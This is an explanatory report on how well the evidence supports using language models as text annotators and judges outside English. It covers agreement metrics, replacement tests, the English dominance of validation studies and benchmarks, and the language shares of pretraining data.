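# Whether language models can replace human annotators outside English: what the evidence covers

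## What annotators do and how a model is tested as their replacement

Text annotation is the work of assigning labels or scores to texts according to written instructions. Political scientists use it to count how many speeches attack an opponent, health researchers to find posts that express doubt about vaccines, and software companies to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. For decades the annotators were all people, whether research assistants, subject experts, or crowd workers hired by the task on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Since 2023 researchers have given more of this work to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to process and produce language. A model labels a text for a fraction of a cent, and in many tests it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Most of those tests used English texts, so the case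 for replacing annotators in Swahili or Polish relies largely on assuming that the English results carry over.

### From codebook to gold label

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether news coverage has turned hostile to Section 230, the American law that shields websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. The researcher first writes a codebook, which explains the law, lists the permitted labels (positive, negative, neutral) and gives rules for doubtful cases, such as an article that quotes one critic and one defender. Two or more annotators then read the same articles independently and keep the labels they agree on. If they disagree about an article, they discuss it, take a majority vote or drop it. The final label is called the gold label, and the researcher treats it as correct when later testing another annotator or a model.

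Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tried almost exactly this. Before any model was involved, their human annotators failed to code stance successfully in news articles, because the articles mostly dealt with platforms' policies and criticism of them. The stance task therefore used tweets instead, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The codebook asks for the stance towards Section 230, while the methods section describes the stance towards repealing it, which would turn every positive label into a negative one.

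Small differences in instructions can greatly affect how much annotators agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three PhD students label 100 texts for references to an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the same three people reached 0.64 on the same texts. Some of that gain may come from reading the texts twice, but its size suggests that much apparent annotator error comes from unclear instructions.

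### Labelling texts and judging outputs

In the stance example, the texts are the data, and a model that replaces the annotators is a labeller. A model can also act as a judge, scoring or comparing what other models have written. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use judges outside English, separates the two roles because a judge's mistakes lead to wrong conclusions about another system, whereas a labeller's mistakes end up in a dataset.

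*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats for using a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing many systems takes many judgments. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score, say from 1 to 10, which takes fewer judgments but can miss small differences. A judge can also be given a reference answer to compare against. In mathematics, this reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 with the default prompt to 3 of 20.

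### How to measure agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's label matches the gold label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate. Take 1,000 tweets, of which 50 concern Section 230. A model finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 30 others. Its accuracy is 95%, although half of what it flagged is wrong. Precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, is 0.50. Recall, the share of deserving items that the model found, is 0.60. F1 combines them:

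F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.55. The same gap between accuracy and F1 appears on real tasks. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) ran GPT-4 on 27 tasks from 11 social science datasets. The data were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Median accuracy was 0.85, but median F1 was 0.71. On nine of the tasks, either precision or recall fell below 0.5.

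Raw agreement needs no gold label. It is the share of items on which two or more raters give the same label, whoever they are. But two people flipping coins agree half the time, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an annotator and a model label the same 100 tweets. Each labels 50 supportive and 50 hostile, and they agree on 80. If their labels were independent, the chance that both would choose "supportive" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance for "hostile" is the same, so they would agree on half the tweets by chance. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

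This version is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that many recent studies report, also works with missing labels and ordered scales. All three can be far lower than raw agreement when nearly every item has the same label.

When a judge gives scores, researchers often test it with rank correlation, which compares the judge's ordering with the human raters' and ignores the size of the scores. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If human raters rank five chatbots and the judge swaps only the top two, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the human raters do still gets a 1. This is harmless when the goal is to rank systems, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to use.

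### What "replace" can mean

The least demanding standard is that the model match the average annotator. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a statistical test. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement drops. By default, the model may raise disagreement by up to a tenth of its human level. If the humans' agreement (alpha) is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the model may add 0.04, and the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56, with allowance for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

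The study covered 18 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, and 20 datasets, 12 of them text. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one text dataset, and none passed on another, about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes an older test that compares the model with each annotator in turn. The model passes if it beats at least half of them, with an allowance for its lower cost.

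Both tests compare a model with the particular people who labelled the data. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test below 0.2. The margin also widens as annotators disagree more. A pass in a language where annotators were hard to find and poorly briefed would therefore be weaker evidence that the model can replace them than the same pass in English.

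A model can also pass against annotators as a whole but fail within some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Experts disagree with each other, which complicates the seemingly stricter test of matching their labels. For two of their tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited political scientists who specialised in the subject. The experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the texts where 13 models agreed most, and 60% of the time on the texts where the models agreed least. When a model's label differs from an expert's, the model may be wrong, the expert may be wrong, or the text may support both readings. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence. Pangakis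 and Wolken argue that nobody can detect a model's biases without human labels. Outside English, the second point seems more important, because several models with little training in a language could agree with each other and all be wrong.

A researcher may only need the study to reach the same conclusion with model labels as with human ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) count three kinds of wrong conclusion: finding an effect that does not exist (Type I), missing one that does (Type II), and getting an effect's direction backwards (Type S). Across all the models and prompts they tried, at least one combination gave a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and at least one gave the right conclusion in 98.9%. When they kept only the top models, the first figure fell to 66.5%. Even a highly accurate model can lead to a wrong conclusion, because errors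 that fall mostly on one party, year or language can create a difference that the texts do not contain.

### The English results that started the practice

Gilardi and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and crowd workers in the United States the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. They measured accuracy against labels set by research assistants. Between March and May 2023, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Its accuracy in deciding whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83%.

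Two details weaken the result. The gold standard included only texts on which both research assistants agreed, which removed the hardest ones. The paper also reports raw agreement of 56% among crowd workers, 79% between the assistants and up to 97% for ChatGPT. The human figures compare different people, while ChatGPT's compares repeated runs of one model, which can make the same mistake each time. Of the 500 tweets collected in 2023, 339 were in English, and the paper leaves performance across multiple languages to further research.

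Three months later, Zheng and colleagues published the founding result on using models as judges. They had six models answer 80 questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%.

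Guessing would give 50% agreement in the first setting and 33% in the second. Correcting for this with the kappa formula gives GPT-4 0.70 in the first setting and 0.49 in the second, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 for humans. GPT-4 does as well as a person in both, but "over 80%" makes agreement look stronger than it was. Agreement also rose from 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. All these findings rest on English, according to the 2026 survey of multilingual judging.

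Models have improved a great deal since then. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a set of 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, all in English, which models sort into praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and remarks on procedure. In runs from September 2025, the ten best of 59 cheap models matched the reference labels 97% to 99.8% of the time, and most could label 50,000 posts for five dollars or less. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% of the labels on the half of the posts that covers all five categories evenly. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored 76% on that half and 4% on a set of difficult sarcastic posts.

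The reference labels came from three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only if all three agreed, then checked the labels personally. The benchmark therefore shows that cheap models reproduce the labels of expensive ones on posts where the expensive ones agree. The five top scorers all came from Google and OpenAI, which also built two of the three models that supplied the labels.

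The study by Nakamura and colleagues is more informative for comparing models with people. On the seven of its 14 tasks where human agreement was higher, the three coders averaged an alpha of 0.61 with one another. Twelve of the 13 models, a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the coders at between 0.47 and 0.64. The study compared tasks and models but did not test whether language made a difference.

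### Low-resource languages and parallel items

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, though it may have many speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens with two official national languages that have 29 million and 18 million native speakers. One had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the main catalogues of language data, while the other had 5,500 articles and two entries. The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, using Wikipedia as a proxy for unlabelled text and the catalogues as a proxy for labelled datasets.

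| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
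| 4, "Underdogs" | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages. The classes describe the data that existed around 2020 and are only a rough guide to how well a current model handles a language. Studies also define "low-resource" differently, so two papers that use the term may mean quite different languages.

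Comparing a model's performance across languages fairly is difficult. If a model scores 0.80 on English tweets and 0.60 on Zulu ones, the Zulu tweets may cover harder topics, or the Zulu annotators may have worked from a worse codebook. Parallel items remove much of this doubt by presenting the same content in several languages, usually through translation. But translation can flatten slang and sarcasm, and a Zulu speaker would be unlikely to post a Zulu version of an American tweet about Section 230. Parallel items are best for isolating the effect of language, while texts originally written in a language give a better idea of how a model will do on the material researchers study in that language.

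## How much of the evidence comes from English text

No single audit measures how much of the evidence on language models as annotators comes from English. Different teams have reviewed papers that test models as labellers, papers that use them as judges, and the tests that developers cite when they claim a model handles many languages. Each team sampled differently and counted different things, so their percentages cannot be combined into one figure.

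### Text labelling

For labelling, the best count comes from the literature review in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which searched five databases and narrowed 1,592 papers to 93. The 93 papers date from 2022 to 2025 and either test models on social science labelling tasks or advise researchers on how to use them. About 75% studied only English, according to an appendix. Of the 93, 85 recommend models for annotation, at least under certain conditions, so most of these recommendations come from papers that studied only English. The range of models is also narrow, with GPT models appearing in more than 80% of the papers.

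The 75% is based on a count of papers, so it doesn't reflect how many languages or texts each paper covers. A paper on English and German falls in the remaining quarter, as does a paper on twenty African languages, and a test on 200 tweets counts as much as a test on 200,000. The sample also consists of papers about the method, so it would probably leave out a political science paper that used GPT-4 to label Polish speeches and reported a finding about Polish politics.

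Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, audited applied studies that used language models for measurement. They started with 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025, narrowed these to 246 by keyword, and then read those to select 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. In 47 of the tasks, a model labelled or coded data. The audit's codebook has entries for the prompt, the model, the temperature setting and the expertise of the human annotators, but none for the language of the texts, so the share of tasks in English is unknown. At least one task went beyond English, since an example prompt is about a Turkish post, and one of the 27 titles mentions "multilingual" analysis.

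That gap matters more because many of the checks were limited. For eight of the 50 tasks, the researchers reported no validation. One study compared the model with people on 50 of 68,000 posts. A check of 50 posts split evenly across ten languages would cover five in each.

### Judging outputs

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives the widest count of papers on language models as judges. It covers the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing papers, as of 14 November 2025. The team searched titles and abstracts and found 650 papers that mentioned both a language model and a term for judging or evaluating. Of these, 49 also contained "multilingual", "low-resource" or a close variant. The team read those 49 and kept the 33 in which a model judged outputs in a multilingual or low-resource setting.

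English probably dominates this literature, but the count of 33 papers out of 650 does not show by how much. The search cannot establish that the other 617 papers, 95% of the total, used only English. It included no names of languages, so it would miss a paper whose abstract describes judging Korean text but never uses the word "multilingual". Only four of the 33 papers deal with a single language (Arabic, Nepali, Romanian and Turkish), which suggests that the search missed others like them. The total of 650 also overstates the number of judge studies, because words like "judge" appear in papers where people do the judging. Of the 49 papers that the team read, 16 fell outside the survey's scope.

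Two of those 16 papers had deliberately avoided model judges, one because of their low reliability in low-resource languages. A survey of papers that use model judges leaves out researchers who decided against them, so it may make the judges look more widely trusted than they are.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or gold labels in at least one language. Based on a tally of the survey's appendix, 15 of those 23 checked every language they used, three checked some, two checked only English and three did not specify. The table splits the papers by whether they include a low-resource language, which the survey defines as one in classes 0 to 3 on the scale of Joshi and colleagues.

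| Languages in which the paper compared its judge with human or gold labels | Papers with a low-resource language | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Every language used | 10 | 5 |
| Some of them | 3 | 0 |
| English only | 0 | 2 |
| Not specified | 2 | 1 |
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 14 |

Only two of the 23 papers with a comparison in the survey's appendix made it in English alone, which does not support the survey's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English. Ten of the 19 papers with low-resource languages checked every language, compared with five of the other 14, so they were no less careful than the rest, though the numbers are too small to say that they were more careful.

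The gap is clearest in the studies that cover the most languages. Six of the 33 papers covered more than ten languages, and none of the six checked its judge in all of them. Three checked the judge in some languages, two tested only whether it was consistent, and one assumed its preferences were correct. A team can usually find raters for two languages but probably not for 30.

Even a check in every language can be weak. At least one of the 15 papers reported a single figure pooled over its languages, which could hide a poor result in one of them. Many languages are also missing. None of the 33 papers includes an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa are Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. The judges are dated too. GPT models appear in 26 of the papers, and the search stopped in November 2025, so it covers no judges released in 2026.

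### Multilingual benchmarks

Developers often cite results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, to support the claim that a model handles a language. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed non-English benchmarks in computational linguistics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) to filter the abstracts and reviewed the remainder by hand, which left 2,024 papers. Although they excluded benchmarks that were only in English, English was still the most frequent language, with nearly 1,000 appearances. Because of that exclusion, the count shows how often English appears alongside other languages in multilingual tests, not its share of all benchmarks.

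Of these benchmarks, 61.4% used text that people originally wrote in the language of the test, 13.2% used human translations, and 8.8% used Google Translate. Smaller shares used other translation tools.

A later audit seems to contradict this. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks that contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They found the benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and community collections, used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the details, and checked the output by hand. They counted each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these instances, 56% were translations from English, 36% were native to the language, and the rest were partial adaptations.

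But the same audit found that only 35% of the datasets were translations from English. The two figures differ because a translated dataset usually covers many languages. Suppose one team translates an English quiz into 30 languages, and nine other teams each write a new test in their own language. Nine of the ten datasets are original, but 30 of the 39 non-English tests are translations. Most datasets can therefore be original even if a model's score in a given language usually comes from a translation.

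Translation was most common for the languages with the least data. Native text made up about 40% of instances for the best-resourced class of languages and about 20% for the worst-resourced.

The audit gives inconsistent figures for how many languages appear in only one dataset. The abstract gives 36%, while the body gives "48 of 219 languages (37%)". But 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% of 219 is about 79 languages. Nothing else in the paper settles which number is wrong, so the safest reading is that at least a fifth of the languages have only one test, with no second dataset to check the result against.

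The range of tasks is also uneven. The best-resourced languages had tests in a median of 14 of the 15 task categories, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically had tests in one to three. For class 0, translation made up 29% of the testing, and sentiment analysis and other classification 25%. The classification tests are more relevant to annotation than to most other uses, since classifying texts is close to what an annotator does. Instruction following, which matters for any labeller with a long codebook, made up 1%.

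Developers do not always use the multilingual tests that exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues also reviewed the reports for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that about 35% gave no multilingual results. The most popular multilingual tests each appeared in only four of the 23 reports, and tests written natively in African or Indian languages hardly appeared.

### Translated and localised tests

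If most scores outside English come from translated tests, it matters whether those tests measure the right thing. The figures researchers most often cite against translated tests come from Wu and colleagues, who compared translated benchmarks with a localised one, built from local material. They ranked 30 models by benchmark score and compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The votes ran to 30 December 2024, so every model is at least two years old.

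The localised benchmark was CMMLU, a set of questions from real Chinese exams. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking. For MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in English, the correlation was 0.47 when Google's translation into Chinese was used and 0.49 with a human translation. These numbers come from one language and one localised test, although the abstract presents them as a finding about localised benchmarks in general.

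They also do not isolate the effect of translation. CMMLU has different questions from MMLU, so the gap could come from the subject matter. Replacing machine translation with human translation raised the correlation by only 0.01, which suggests that clumsy wording was not the main problem. Two other translated tests had higher correlations in Chinese than the localised CMMLU. ARC (science questions) reached 0.82, and MGSM (school mathematics problems) reached 0.86.

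With only 30 models, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for the machine-translated MMLU. The intervals overlap a great deal, but that alone does not rule out a real difference, because the same models were tested on both benchmarks. The evidence is consistent with the view that local content matters, but one comparison in one language is weak evidence for a general rule.

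Annotation also takes a different skill from the one Chatbot Arena voters judge. They choose the answer they prefer, often to a request for a piece of writing, whereas a labeller has to apply definitions consistently. The test in this study that most resembles labelling is XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.23 in Chinese to 0.59 in Russian. XNLI may be a poor test in Chinese, but it is equally possible that good chatbots are not always good labellers. In that case, a model's popularity in a language is weak evidence of how well it would annotate text in that language.

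Models that saw an English test in training can score too high on its translations as well as on the original, according to earlier work that Uppadhyay and colleagues cite. They checked seven open models released between July 2024 and February 2026 by comparing each model's performance on the questions as written with its performance on paraphrases. A model that does better on the exact wording has probably seen it before. The check flagged 45.5% of the combinations of model and language on MGSM and 67.9% on PAWS-X, a 2019 test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

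Newer tests looked much cleaner. Global MMLU, the human-translated version from December 2024, had a rate of 1.7%, so a test's age seems to matter more than whether it is a translation. But another model wrote the paraphrases, and it may write worse ones in low-resource languages, so a low rate in such a language may reflect a weak check.

### Why English dominates

Much of the evidence comes from English text largely because labelled data is easiest to find in English. A team checking a judge can often download a set of English ratings for free. One paper in the judge survey built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, because an English set already existed. English was also the language in which there was least reason to doubt the judge. Cost is another reason, since translating an English test into 30 languages is cheaper than writing 30 new ones.

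Peer review may also discourage work on other languages. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) studied 15,645 reviews of 7,906 papers from six sets of conference reviews between 2023 and 2025. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the papers from their titles, abstracts and reviews, which put 78% as studying English and 4% as studying a single other language. The model was told to assume English when an abstract named no language but used a well-known English test.

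The study looked for comments that judge a paper by its choice of language. If a paper deals only with Korean, a reviewer who marks it down for not testing Japanese is biased under this definition. The same criticism would be fair if the paper claimed that its method worked for all languages. Unearned praise also counts as bias, for example when a reviewer welcomes a paper for covering a low-resource language and does not discuss its methods.

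Experts first labelled 529 excerpts from reviews, with an agreement of 0.68 (Fleiss' kappa). Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced their labels with an average F1 of 0.87 across three classes (negative bias, positive bias and no bias). The model was then run on all the reviews and found bias in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language, compared with 0.4% of reviews of English papers. For negative bias alone, the rates were 10.5% and 0.35%, a thirtyfold difference.

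A model assigned these labels, so they carry the same risk as any other model annotation. Reviews of a Korean paper presumably mention language more often than reviews of an English one, which gives the model more chances to flag a fair comment as biased. However, on the excerpts that experts had labelled, the model missed bias more often than it flagged fair comments. A thirtyfold gap is also hard to explain by classification errors alone.

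It is less clear how much this bias contributes to the dominance of English. The public reviews come mostly from accepted papers, so the study cannot show how often the bias led to rejection. If biased reviews lead to rejection, the true rate of bias is higher than the measured rate. But about 85% of the reviews of non-English papers contained no such bias, and many researchers probably choose English because of the available data, before any reviewer sees their work.

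In the excerpts that experts had labelled as negative bias, the most common complaint (62%) was that a method tested in one language might not work in others. The complaint was unfair to those papers, because they had not claimed that it would. The same complaint is reasonable when someone tests a model on English tweets and recommends it for annotation in general.

### Whether English results carry over

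The main reason to doubt that results from English hold in other languages is that English is close to a best case. In low-resource languages, both the model and the means of checking it are likely to be weaker. An average over the languages that researchers have tested would probably overstate how well models perform in the untested ones. The judge survey found that reliability varied by language in the papers that tested low-resource languages directly.

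Meaning can differ between places as well as languages. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named the concept they wanted to measure in a word or short phrase but did not define it, which left the definition to the model. In one task, they asked only whether a post was offensive. Desai and colleagues warn that for concepts that vary between cultures, such as political extremism, the result may reflect one culture's interpretation. Agreement with American annotators on American posts would not reveal this problem, because the model may well interpret the concept as those annotators do.

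The absence of Zulu from a set of papers reflects what researchers chose to study, and a model may still label Zulu perfectly well. Wu and colleagues' comparison offers some evidence for this possibility, since its mathematics and science tests tracked human rankings about as well in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. Models have also improved since most of these studies, so they may now succeed where they once failed.

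This reply is correct and rules out the claim that models fail in Zulu, but it doesn't support the claim that they succeed. The five languages in Wu and colleagues' comparison all have a great deal of text. The correlations show only that the tests rank models in a similar order to human voters, so every model could still be worse in Russian than in English.

English results seem to be better evidence for some languages and tasks than for others. It is reasonable to expect a model to sort Dutch news articles by topic about as well as English ones, and to confirm this with a modest check. English results are barely evidence of how well a model can detect sarcasm in Maasai.

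A researcher working in one language can often test whether a model can replace the annotators with only about 100 items and three human labels for each. Collecting those 300 labels is far less work than labelling 50,000 posts by hand. For a study of 30 languages, the same test requires 9,000 labels and raters in every language.

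## How much of the pretraining data is English

Developers pretrain language models on trillions of words of text, and in most models with available figures, most of that text is English. English made up 92.65% of the data for GPT-3 (2020) and 89.70% for Llama 2 (2023). Few developers have published a full breakdown since, so researchers must estimate the share for newer models. Measuring by words instead of documents can also change the share by tens of percentage points.

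### Documents, words, bytes and tokens

A document is usually one web page, book or code file. A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a whole word or a piece of one. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. Saying the same thing therefore takes more tokens in a language that was rare in the tokenizer's own training text.

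Suppose 90 of 100 documents are in English and ten are in another language that needs three times as many tokens for the same content. If each English document takes 1,000 tokens and each of the others takes 3,000, English makes up 90% of the documents but 75% of the tokens (90,000 of 120,000).

The same thing happens in real collections. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of documents, words and tokens for a set of openly licensed texts with about 2 trillion tokens. The table shows the English shares calculated from these counts. The last column assumes that the code collection contains no documents labelled as English.

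| Unit | English share of the whole corpus | English share without the code collection |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30% | 49% |
| Words | 58% | 63% |
| Tokens | 48% | 56% |

All six figures describe the same corpus. Code lowers the English share most when the share is counted in documents, because code comes in many small files, which make up 39% of the documents but only 14% of the tokens. Document length also affects comparisons between human languages. The corpus has more documents in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, than in Italian, but it has 23 times as many tokens in Italian.

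Word counts don't work for some languages. Langlais and colleagues count words by the spaces between them, but Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. By their count, the Slovenian text has five times as many words as the Japanese text but slightly fewer tokens.

Token counts depend on the tokenizer. Langlais and colleagues report that, on a set of parallel sentences, GPT-2's tokenizer uses 1.23 tokens per English word and 3.72 per Polish word. Gemma 3's uses 1.28 and 2.15. Polish therefore takes 3.0 times as many tokens per word as English with the older tokenizer and 1.7 times as many with the newer one. Both ratios probably overstate how many more tokens Polish takes for the same content, since Polish has no articles and tends to use fewer words.

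### What developers have disclosed

*All Languages Matter* (2023) gives the GPT-3 figure in a table with no stated unit. French made up 1.82% of the data, German 1.47%, Hindi 0.01% and Bengali less than 0.01%. OpenAI also released document-level statistics for GPT-3, which *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) uses.

The same table in *All Languages Matter* lists Google's PaLM 2 at 70% English, but this is a guess. The previous PaLM model had 22% non-English data and PaLM 2 had more, so the paper assumes 30% for PaLM 2.

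Meta measured the share of each language in Llama 2's pretraining data by counting documents. It identified languages with fastText, a free tool, and accepted a label only when the tool was at least 50% confident. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces the result: 89.70% of documents were English and 8.38% were unknown, a category that includes code. All other identified languages together made up 1.9%, so English accounted for 98% of documents with an identified language. People often shorten the result to "90% English", which wrongly suggests that the remaining 10% was in other languages.

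Meta gave less detail for Llama 3.1 (2024), reporting that its training tokens were about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The 92% that is not multilingual text includes code, so it cannot be read as the English share. The breakdown also does not show how the 8% divides among languages.

Later models have mostly followed Llama 3.1. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models, or groups of models, released up to August 2026. GPT-5.6 drafted the assessments and both researchers verified them. One criterion asks for every language that makes up at least 1% of the documents, with its share and the method of identification. Only Llama 2 and the first Falcon models, both from 2023, met it. No audited model from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft or Mistral did. Mistral's three entries also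 got no credit for stating how much data they used.

A developer can disclose a good deal and still fail the audit's strict criterion. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* singles out BLOOM and OLMo as models whose developers describe their languages, but neither passed the audit. All 14 fully open models in the audit failed, including OLMo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages. Yet the developers of all 14 described their data well enough for outsiders to reconstruct it, so anyone with enough computing power could count the languages.

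Some recent developers publish a multilingual share without a full breakdown. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI team, 2026) reports a share of 7.75% of tokens, spread over 13 languages, for DatologyAI's own models and for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. The share was 5% in the first phase of training and 20% in the last. The paper also cites 12% for SmolLM3 and 20% for Liquid AI's LFM. DatologyAI sells data curation and uses these numbers to argue that a small amount of well-chosen text is enough. As with Llama 3.1, the remainder includes code, so it is not all English.

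Apertus seems to use a much larger share of non-English text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists token counts for four late stages of training, which teach the model to handle longer texts. Among the text datasets listed as English or multilingual, the multilingual ones supply 40% of the tokens in every stage. That figure excludes most of the text in those stages, which comes from a mixed sample that the table does not divide by language. One of the multilingual datasets also contains translations into English. The 34% multilingual share in *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, covers only the examples that taught the pretrained model to follow instructions.

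Closed models are the hardest to assess because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no language breakdown for their current ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly on data properties, which include language composition. A California law has required summaries of training data since January 2026, but AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* lists the required contents as sources, data types, copyrighted material and personal information, and does not mention languages.

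### English on the web

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies much of the text for pretraining and is a useful baseline. Roughly 40% of its documents are in English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) sampled 100,000 documents longer than 1,000 characters and found that 43.0% were in English, 9.8% in Russian, 6.4% in German, and 5.1% each in French and Spanish.

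Llama 2's figures also count documents, so they can be compared with those from the Common Crawl sample. English's share of Llama 2's data was about twice its share of the web. Russian made up 0.13% of Llama 2's data, about 1/75 of its share in the sample. Much of the gap must come from what developers select. The DatologyAI team notes that English has several large, carefully filtered public collections, while those for other languages are more fragmented.

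The web itself poorly reflects the languages people speak. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers but accounts for 0.0127% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that may contain errors.

Shares this small are also unreliable because software identifies the language of each page. If a tool mislabelled one English page in 1,000 as Gujarati, those pages would make up 0.04% of the crawl, three times the reported Gujarati share. The Common Crawl Foundation has released a test of language identification in 109 languages to help improve these tools. Langlais and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many multilingual datasets contained less than 50% usable text, and 15 contained none. For a rare language, the true share could be well below the published one.

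### Estimating the mix from a tokenizer

Even developers of closed models often publish their tokenizers so that customers can work out what a request will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer can reveal the mix of languages in the text used to train it.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and then counts again. Thousands of repetitions produce an ordered list of merges. Each merge was the most frequent pair at that point, so the order contains information about the text.

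Take a tokenizer built from only English and Spanish, with invented frequencies. In English samples, "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 pairs and "de" 5 times. In Spanish, "th" occurs 2 times and "de" 25 times. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then "th" was at least as frequent in the mix. With *a* as the English share:

30a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 5a + 25(1 − a)

This gives an English share of at least 48%. Suppose the next merge was "de", ahead of "ng", and that "ng" occurs 20 times in English and 5 times in Spanish. The same calculation then gives an English share of at most 57%, so the two merges together place it between 48% and 57%.

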